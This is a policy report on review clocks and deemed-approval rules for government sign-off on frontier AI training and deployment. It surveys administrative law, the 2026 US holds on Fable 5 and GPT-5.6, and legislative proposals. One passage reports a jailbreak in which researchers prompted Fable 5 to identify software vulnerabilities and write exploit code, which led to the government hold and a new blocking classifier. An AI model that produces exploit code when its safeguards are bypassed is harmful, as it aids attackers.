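# Review deadlines and deemed approval for government sign-off on AI training and deployment

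## What are review deadlines and deemed approval?

A review deadline is a legal limit on how long a public authority may take to answer a request for permission. Deemed approval is one possible rule for missed deadlines, under which the law treats the authority's silence as approval. Legislatures have applied such rules to company mergers, building permits and many ordinary business licences, often in response to complaints about slow officials. Several proposals would require government approval to train or release frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, which raises the question of what should happen if the government doesn't answer.

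Suppose that several states together own or govern a frontier AI laboratory, called a joint lab here. Its engineers have prepared a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and they ask the member governments for permission to start. A month later nobody has replied, the chips are still idle, and the lab cannot tell why. The governments may not have decided, because the request is in a ministry where no one is qualified to read it, or because each government is waiting for another to act first. Or one government may want the run stopped and have found that it can stop it by not replying. If it refused openly, it would have to give reasons, which the other members could examine and dispute. By delaying instead, it can veto the run without giving any.

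Existing designs for joint labs contain approvals that could go unanswered in this way. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a think tank's plan for a European lab, would have a board of national political representatives approve significant steps in scaling up and spreading the lab's models. The plan warns of political interference and of paralysis as membership grows, and says a member could lose its place for deliberate obstruction. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes draft treaty text. Member countries would need the joint organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, and deploying one of the organisation's own models would require two thirds of the votes. The draft sets no deadline for either decision. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so if the threshold is two thirds of all votes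 rather than of votes cast, an American representative could block a deployment by never voting.

### How a review clock works

A review clock is the legal time limit within which an authority must decide. In the United States, a review clock that binds an authority that issues permits is usually called a shot clock. A waiting period instead binds the applicant, who may not act until a fixed time has passed and may then go ahead unless someone has stopped them.

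Some review clocks start when the authority receives the application, and others start only once the authority has confirmed that the file is complete enough to judge. In *Silence is Golden?*, de Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) found the first rule in the Netherlands and the second in Germany and France. The Dutch legislature chose receipt to give officials a reason to ask early for missing documents, and the clock pauses until those documents arrive. Under the second rule, an authority can keep the clock from starting by repeatedly finding gaps in the file. French law at the time applied this rule only where silence would count as consent; otherwise, the period normally ran from receipt.

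With frontier AI, there would be a lot of room to argue over whether an application is complete. As Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, there are no agreed methods for measuring whether humans could lose control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Until such methods exist, nobody can say with confidence what a complete file on a training run contains. The EU's law on services, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), has two modest protections that could carry over. The authority must tell the applicant as quickly as possible which documents are missing. It must also acknowledge the application and state how long the review period is, what means of redress are available and, where the rule applies, that silence will count as approval.

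Review periods vary in length. De Graaf and Hoogstra compared standard periods of eight weeks in the Netherlands, two months in France and three months in Germany. For mergers, the European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and 90 working days if it opens a formal investigation, according to Athanasiadou and Eliantonio (2020), in *Silence of the EU authorities*. Those 90 working days take at least 18 weeks, whereas a period that EU law states simply in days includes weekends and holidays. Some published time limits are not binding. The EU's food safety agency need only "endeavor" to give its opinion on a genetically modified food within six months. For US agencies, the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* separates nonbinding time frames from hard statutory deadlines. Where Congress has set neither, an agency must still act "within a reasonable time", but the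 applicant has no specific date to cite.

The review clock can also be suspended, often while the applicant answers questions. This is called stopping the clock, or tolling. An extension instead adds time to the review period. The EU services law allows one extension, only for complex cases, and the authority must give its reasons before the original period ends. The rules on genetically modified food are looser and let the agency extend the period by an unspecified amount whenever it asks for more information. Applicants can also restart the clock by withdrawing a request and submitting it again, which is known as withdraw and refile. They may do so reluctantly, if the authority has hinted that it will otherwise refuse the request.

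The real wait can therefore be much longer than the deadline in the statute. If a 60-day review starts after a 30-day completeness check, pauses for 45 days of questions and is then extended once by 30 days, the deadline falls on day 165.

### What a missed deadline can mean

A lapse is the passing of a deadline without a decision. The law can give it any of these meanings:

- Nothing follows. A White House office had at most 120 days to approve or reject draft food-safety rules, and it kept them for a year, as Farber and O'Connell (2014), in *The Lost World of Administrative Law*, recount.
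- The applicant may proceed without approval. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed this for the evaluation of new models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty.
- The law treats the request as granted, which is deemed approval. If the European Commission takes no decision on a notified merger within its 25 working days, the merger counts as cleared.
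- The law treats the request as denied. This is deemed refusal, and its usual purpose is to let the applicant appeal. A person who asks an EU institution to reconsider withholding a document, and hears nothing, can go to court as if the institution had said no.
- The request moves up to a higher authority. A joint lab's charter could, for instance, send any request that its board had left unanswered for 30 days to the members' heads of government.
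- A court orders the authority to act. After the US Food and Drug Administration missed several deadlines under the food-safety statute, a federal judge told it in April 2013 to propose new ones that it would meet.

ACA-Europe, an association of the highest administrative courts in the EU, groups national rules into a negative model, in which silence means refusal, and a positive model, in which it means approval. Most legal systems use both. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio found that the EU's own institutions don't follow a single model either. Mergers and state subsidies are deemed approved if the EU doesn't respond in time. For medicines, genetically modified crops and pesticides, the rules set various deadlines but attach no specific consequence to missing them. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio find the lack of deemed approval understandable here, because a slow office should not end up authorising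 a substance that harms people. By the same reasoning, an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon should not receive deemed approval.

### The difference between "may proceed" and "is approved"

Freedom to proceed and deemed approval look alike just after the deadline, because the applicant can act under either, but they differ later.

If the end of the review period merely allows the applicant to proceed, the authority has taken no position and can still finish its review and use whatever powers it holds to restrict the activity. Under US merger law, for example, companies may close their deal once the waiting period ends, but the government can still sue to undo it. US courts have generally been unwilling to strip an agency of its power for missing a deadline. According to an Open Casebook text on administrative law, Justice Scalia once argued for that penalty for overdue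 regulations, but his argument did not prevail. EU law is mostly similar, although an investigation into dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) can no longer end in a valid decision once it overruns its time limit.

Deemed approval gives the applicant a permit, so an authority that changes its mind has to revoke it under whatever rules protect permit holders. In the French system that de Graaf and Hoogstra describe, the authority could revoke a permit only if it was unlawful, and usually only within two months or while an appeal was pending. Dutch law gave the authority more freedom to revoke, with a special six-week power on top of the ordinary ones. Because approval by silence comes with no written conditions, Dutch law automatically adds the standard conditions for that type of permit. A government might agree to a training run only if the lab guards the model against theft.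 If the approval came by silence, that condition would be missing unless the law already supplied it.

Third parties may still go to court to challenge a permit that was granted because the authority did not respond in time. The prevailing view in all three countries was that they would probably win, for instance because nobody had given reasons for the decision. In France, there was in principle no time limit on such challenges if the authority had failed to give proper notice of the permit.

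OpenAI's proposal belongs on the "may proceed" side. If a company released a model after the deadline lapsed, it would have no official finding that the model was safe, and it could still be liable for severe harms. CAISI could not block the release even if it finished its evaluation, because it could only make recommendations. Other parts of government might still intervene. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the US government for using export-control law against an Anthropic model that customers already had.

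### Who bears the cost when officials do nothing

If nothing happens when officials miss a deadline, the applicant bears all the losses from the delay, including idle equipment and lost time. Deemed refusal also leaves the applicant waiting, but it gives them a decision to contest and protects the public interest that the permit is meant to serve. An applicant who must seek a court order has to pay for a lawsuit as well as wait.

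Deemed approval shifts the burden of a late decision from the applicant to the public and third parties. De Graaf and Hoogstra observe that the interests of these groups give way without anyone having weighed them. The rule does press the authority to work faster, but an authority that sees the deadline coming can also issue a protective denial, a refusal meant mainly to avoid a deemed approval, which puts the burden back on the applicant.

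Freedom to proceed after a missed deadline puts risk on both sides. The public is exposed to an activity that nobody has finished examining, and the applicant invests knowing that the government may intervene later. Khan objects to OpenAI's version because the duty would bind "least when capacity is thinnest". An overloaded evaluator would miss more deadlines, so more models would be released unexamined. Khan suggests either matching funding to the workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

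Some rules put pressure on the officials themselves. Escalation takes up their superiors' time and shows who failed to answer. In Spain, ACA-Europe reports, the staff who handle a case and the heads of the bodies that decide it are directly responsible by law for meeting the deadline and can be disciplined if they miss it. A sovereign government that sits on a joint lab's board can't be disciplined this way. International bodies have another option, the silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. Any member can still stop the proposal, but the others will know who objected and can ask for reasons.

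### Which AI decisions might need sign-off

Developing a frontier model involves several decisions at which a government could demand a say, and a lapse would have different effects at each.

The earliest point for government sign-off is the start of a training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts risk assessments before training in the first phase of regulation and a gate at release in the fourth. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or refuse both the training of new models and wider permissions for existing systems. A government that misses a deadline for reviewing a training run can still order the lab to halt the run partway, though this would waste some computation.

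A lab may then use a finished model internally, to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has used it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats internal use as a separate decision. In its scheme, an oversight board reviews the evaluation results and sets rules for internal use before giving vetted staff and AI systems access. The board belongs to the company, but a government could require its own approval at the same point.

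Limited release opens the model to chosen customers. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A review deadline would have to apply separately to each customer, or the last customer on the list could wait indefinitely. General release opens the model to the public, and OpenAI would place the CAISI evaluation at this stage. As long as the developer runs the model on computers it controls, it can still change the safeguards or withdraw the service.

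Releasing a model's weights removes that option. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. Just Security explains that anyone who has them can run the model without restrictions or modify it for harmful ends. Khan notes that the developer also can no longer see what goes wrong. CFG would therefore publish the weights of a joint lab's less dangerous models, license those of riskier ones to qualified firms, and offer the most dangerous only as a hosted service. Forethought rightly lists weight release as a major decision separate from deployment. Once the public has copied the weights, the authority cannot recall the model, so it no longer matters whether the lapse meant "may proceed" or "is approved".

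## How long have governments held up AI models so far?

The US government restricted access to new frontier models twice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview for 13 days. Officials faced no review deadline in either case. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that mentions a 30-day period for examining models, but it doesn't require officials to make a decision in that period, and the review framework it called for did not exist yet.

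### What the 30 days in the executive order mean

On 19 May a White House cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers on a different version, but Trump called off the signing two days later. That draft had a 90-day review period, and sources disagree on whether it would have been mandatory. The law firm Steptoe writes that the review was reportedly mandatory, as does The Next Web, which adds that the government would have gained formal authority to evaluate models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the 90 days as a time frame for voluntary submission. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), published the day before the planned signing, also describes a voluntary framework, citing the news site The Information. The voluntary reading looks more likely, because the Reuters report came before the cancellation and so couldn't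 have been influenced by later talk of how far Trump had retreated.

The signed text of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could use the framework to ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that officials set in a classified process. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and could help choose those partners.

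The 30 days count back from a date the developer picks, whereas a review deadline would run from the developer's request. If a developer planned to give its partners the model on 1 October, it could give officials access from 1 September. The order does not say what happens if officials are still testing on 1 October. But it does say that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so the developer could presumably give its partners the model anyway, though without a clearance.

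The order sets no deadline for the director of the National Security Agency to decide whether a model is covered. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect models to be released to trusted partners before the public, but the order doesn't limit how long that stage may last. A developer who thinks officials are taking too long can't rely on the order in court, because under a standard clause it creates no enforceable rights.

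Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, find no penalty in the order for staying out. But they warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, and they suggest that developers plan release dates around a possible 30-day wait.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both models under export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology abroad.

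Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law because it applied to people who only used a model.

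The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

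Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

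Anthropic also agreed to a set of security commitments, after which the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In its own post, Anthropic lists giving the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work alongside the evaluators, and providing computing power for government tests. It says some of this continues older work and some is new. It is impossible to tell how much Anthropic would have offered if its models had still been online, but a company whose main product is switched off has little bargaining power.

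Whether the danger justified the hold is disputed. Anthropic ran the same tests on its older and weaker models and on some competitors' models, and found that every one it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the directive contained no technical reasoning to weigh against it.

Anthropic also says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That testing didn't protect the release, and a deadline for it wouldn't have either, unless the law had also limited what officials could do to a model after examining it.

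### GPT-5.6

The second hold began before release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance.

OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected to start with only about 20 customers, each approved by the government. The preview opened on those terms on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the customers more gently, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and adds that such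 a process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, cites a source who said on 7 July that the administration had approved the launch. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

| Model | Hold began | Government eased or ended it | General access |
|---|---|---|---|
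| Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June (day 18) | 1 July (day 19) |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June for some US organisations (day 14); 30 June, controls lifted (day 18) | None planned; partners' access restored 1 July (day 19) |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 7 July, reported green light (day 11) | 9 July (day 13) |

How long the government held up GPT-5.6 depends heavily on when the count starts. The public launch came about six weeks after the first previews for officials, longer than the 30 days in the executive order, but less than two weeks after the restricted preview began. A law that set a review deadline for such cases would have to specify which event starts the clock, and a company that wants a quick answer would have good reason to prefer the first preview for officials.

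### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, within their 60-day deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies saw the document at a meeting on 4 August, but an Axios *Scoop* (2026) from September says they were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory.

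The public information comes from accounts by people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August describes a 30-day government review before release. It applies only to closed models, those whose weights the developer does not release, and only if they are state of the art and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for finishing it. None of these accounts mentions a rule for reviews that run past 30 days.

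The framework may also make delays more harmful to developers. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and these sit idle during the review. Each model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a developer's own staff could use the new model little, if at all, during the review. If so, an open-ended review would hold up internal use of the model, including research, as well as sales. Keeping a dangerous model away from most staff may still be a sensible precaution.

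Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September.

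### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics on the left and the right think that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created one but argues that the sequence of steps did. The government disclaimed any licensing, then took a leading company's models off the market ten days later. It next made a request to OpenAI, which had seen this happen and complied. The government then wrote the rules for future releases in private. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

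The White House denies that AI releases need government permission. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios about GPT-5.6, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

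Both can be right, because the two cases differ legally. A binding order required Anthropic to get approval before foreigners could use its models. OpenAI received only a request, and Executive Order 14409 set no penalty for refusing. The Center for American Progress infers an implicit threat from the timing, though it cites no explicit one. The inference is reasonable, because OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were offline and went along with terms it openly disliked.

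Whether officials call their review a grant of permission affects whether it can be late. If they grant no permission, a developer hasn't formally requested any, so a review deadline has no start date. OpenAI could not have complained of a late decision, since officially there was no decision to make. A licensing law would give the government more formal power, but it would also create a dated application and a decision that a court could review. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim.

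In its June statement, Anthropic asked for a government power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, contrasted a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive with the "standardless export letter" the company received. The Center for American Progress would also let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that it disclosed the restriction and courts could review it. The Center worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested go ahead. That example is hypothetical, but an informal hold with no end date would be well suited to such favouritism.

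### The December accord

The newest deadlines apply to the companies. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House with four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

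None of the listed commitments limits how long the government may spend reviewing a model. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline either. If a company or the White House later decides to wait for an auditor's findings before a release, the accord would not limit that wait. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company would not break the law by missing one of the dates it committed to.

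### China's filing rules

China has had a formal procedure for longer. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The filing follows China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which, as issued, gave the internet regulator 30 working days to register a complete file or tell the applicant why it would not register an incomplete one. The 2023 measures set no comparable period for the security assessment, so a developer could not know when its service could open.

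### What a deadline would have changed

A 30-day limit, counted from the start of each American hold, would not have shortened either one. A 10-day limit might have, but Anthropic needed some of its 19 days to build and test the new classifier. A government short of time might also have refused to lift the controls.

The companies would have gained more from knowing when the wait would end. OpenAI could tell its customers only that it hoped for a broad release "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no date by which the government had to reconsider. Anthropic also had to work out for itself what officials wanted fixed, a problem that no deadline would have solved. Requiring the government to give its reasons on the first day would probably have saved Anthropic more time than a deadline.

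In Anthropic's case, foreign governments lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the United States did not need their agreement. Many of them had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. A member of a joint lab could likewise use its own export-control law to stop a release, even if the lab's charter set strict deadlines for members' approval, unless the charter also covered export controls.

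Two holds by one government within a month are too few to establish how long such delays usually last. Both arose from worries about hacking, and both companies were able to send experts to Washington or retrain a safeguard within days. A smaller developer might have waited longer. Both holds also ended in release, so they don't show how long officials would spend on a model they thought too dangerous to release. Neither hold concerned a training run. The closest either came to stalling research was the ban on Anthropic's foreign staff using the company's own models.

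Later delays may be harder to count. Journalists could date the summer's holds because one took a popular product offline and OpenAI announced the other. Under the unpublished framework, a company could agree to delay a release by three weeks before it had told anyone the original date.

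## What deadlines do AI laws and proposals set?

The EU's AI Act already treats silence as approval in one situation, when a company wants to test certain AI products outside the laboratory. For frontier models, the most detailed deadlines come from US bills and proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some limit how long a government may take to review a model, and others how long it may keep a model off the market.

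### The EU's 30-day rule

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants. The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules in the country where the test will take place. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the law treats both the test and the plan as approved.

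Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, however, the company still needs an explicit authorisation. The same plan could therefore go ahead on day 31 in one member state and wait indefinitely in another, because the article sets no other deadline for countries without tacit approval. It also doesn't define an "answer", so an authority might argue that requesting more documents on day 29 is enough to prevent tacit approval.

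A lapse under this rule does fairly limited damage because a test may last only six months and can be extended once, by another six. Under Article 76 of the EU AI Act, the authority can also suspend, end or order changes to a running test, as long as it gives its reasons and explains how the company can challenge the decision.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They extended Article 60 to AI in products covered by one group of EU safety laws and left the 30-day rule unchanged. For a second group of products, which includes cars, trains and aircraft, legislators added the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*. Member states may allow real-world tests of these products, but the company and the authority must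 agree on the plan. The tacit-approval rule does not carry over, so an unanswered request to test a self-driving car does not become a permit. The difference may reflect the separate approval systems that already govern vehicles and aircraft.

None of this applies to training a frontier model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. This exclusion doesn't cover real-world testing, which is why Article 60 can regulate it. A lab in Europe can therefore train a model of any size without asking for approval under the Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to do certain things, such as evaluate the most powerful ones for serious risks, but it doesn't require them to get permission before release.

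The amendments also gave the European Commission's AI Office a deadline that could involve frontier developers. The AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has four months to confirm that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This deadline protects the national authority rather than the developer, and the amendments set no consequence for missing it.

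### OpenAI's proposal to allow release after a missed deadline

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. The law would set the time limit, but OpenAI does not suggest a number of days. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response to them.

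The blueprint does not cover delays that the developer causes, for instance by giving CAISI late access to the model. A statute would need a rule for pausing the review deadline in that case, or developers could benefit from their own delays.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that this rule constrains developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. The remaining checks on a developer would be disclosure and legal liability. Khan considers these workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, since suing a developer after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

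The time-limited extension that Khan prefers would help if CAISI needed two more weeks to finish a test. It would help much less if an evaluator were always short of staff, because the next model would arrive before it had finished the last one. Khan doesn't say how long the extension should be or what should happen when it runs out. If the developer may release the model at that point, the original objection still applies.

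OpenAI's side can reasonably reply that CAISI could not block the release even if it finished on time, so a missed deadline deprives the public of some information about the model but doesn't remove a veto. Outside evaluators might provide part of that information, since developers could share models with them before or during CAISI's review. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after a missed deadline might be unable to sell it to the government, which gives it a reason to let CAISI finish.

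OpenAI also wants the requirement to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This part of the reply is weaker because the blueprint doesn't specify who would decide when CAISI is ready, and an evaluator that can keep up in its first year may fall behind later.

Khan's strongest complaint is about CAISI's lack of power to block a model, which changing the deadline rule would not fix. Khan acknowledges the value of not having a single government censor between a company and its release. But if Congress gave CAISI a veto, OpenAI's lapse rule would become much more dangerous, because a company could release a model that CAISI would have blocked if CAISI missed the deadline.

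### Anthropic's proposal to limit the restriction

Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's and two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and offers lawmakers several options.

In one of them, a government agency would review the safety documents that developers must publish, along with reports from independent evaluators. It could act if:

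- a required document or evaluation was missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

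Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for any of these remedies instead of imposing them itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might be allowed to restrict the model first, but the restriction would end "after a set period" unless a court upheld it. Anthropic does not say how long that period should be.

Developers don't request permission under this option, so a government that wants to stop a model gains nothing by delaying. The model stays on the market until the agency acts, and if the court is slow, the restriction ends and the model returns. The drawback is that a dangerous model could return only because a judge needed more time. Anthropic also mentions fast-tracking these lawsuits, which would make that less likely.

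OpenAI would let the developer release the model if the government's evaluator runs out of time, whereas under Anthropic's framework the developer could be penalised if an independent evaluator didn't have enough time. Anthropic's rule gives developers a reason to start evaluations early, though it could be unfair to a company whose evaluator caused the delay.

An agency could still stall at one point, when confirming that a developer has corrected a violation. A ban on further models would last until the developer had corrected it, and Anthropic sets no deadline for the agency's confirmation. The developer could challenge the ban in an expedited court review but would have to wait for the result.

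### The 2024 Senate bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator King's office, the bill's sponsors compared these reviews to those of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment.

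A developer would test its own model, using an evaluation the office had designed, and send in the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy. The office could then choose to start a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If the office found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why.

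The 90 days would begin when the office accepted the notice, but the bill set no deadline for acceptance. The office could therefore gain time by declining to accept the notice, although the bill let the Commerce Secretary set further timelines by regulation. The office could also ask for more material during the review, and the bill did not specify whether that would pause the 90 days.

The bill also did not specify what would happen if the office missed the deadline. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, refers to "a presumption of approval", but those words do not appear in the bill. The bill was closer to a "may proceed" rule, because it outlawed deployment only after the office had prohibited it and did not require developers to wait during a review. A developer could probably have released its model on day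 91, after the deadline, or even on day 10, during the review.

The office might well have been able to ban the model even after the 90-day limit had passed. The bill required it to announce a prohibition within five days of finishing its review, but did not make its power to prohibit depend on meeting the 90-day limit, and US courts rarely strip an agency of its power for being late. Anyone who knowingly broke such a ban could have gone to prison for up to ten years, so a cautious developer would probably have waited for an answer anyway.

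Under the proposed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a developer that received a ban could have asked for a second review, also due within 90 days, and could have appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days to decide. A company that took each step in turn could have waited about 280 days for a final answer, even if officials met every deadline. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct.

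### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July. Developers would not need government approval to train or release a model. The largest would have to file a disclosure statement, publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, but none of these steps would need government approval either.

The Secretary of Commerce could instead issue an emergency order suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because an order could suspend development, it could halt a training run.

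The Secretary could first suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order after deciding the hearing and before the provisional order ended.

Under these rules, a developer doesn't have to go to court to enforce the deadline. If it asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary never decides, the provisional order expires on day 45 and the developer gets its model back. No final order can replace the expired one, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

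A final order would last 90 days and then lapse unless the Secretary renewed it. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, so a model could stay suspended for years, but each renewal would need a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

The bill is less strict about requests to lift an order early. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. A developer who got no answer would have to sue or wait for the order to expire.

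The government lifted its hold on Fable 5 after 18 days, so a 45-day limit would not have shortened it. The bill's rules on what an order must contain would have helped Anthropic more. The Secretary would have to describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would satisfy the government. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would also normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem.

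The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable. This rule might have prevented the use of export-control law against Anthropic, but officials could get around it by giving a different reason, such as keeping sensitive technology away from foreign nationals. It would also do little about informal requests like the one OpenAI received, because companies can agree to those without an order.

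BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, records that the House referred the bill to committee.

### Other bills and the approval of training runs

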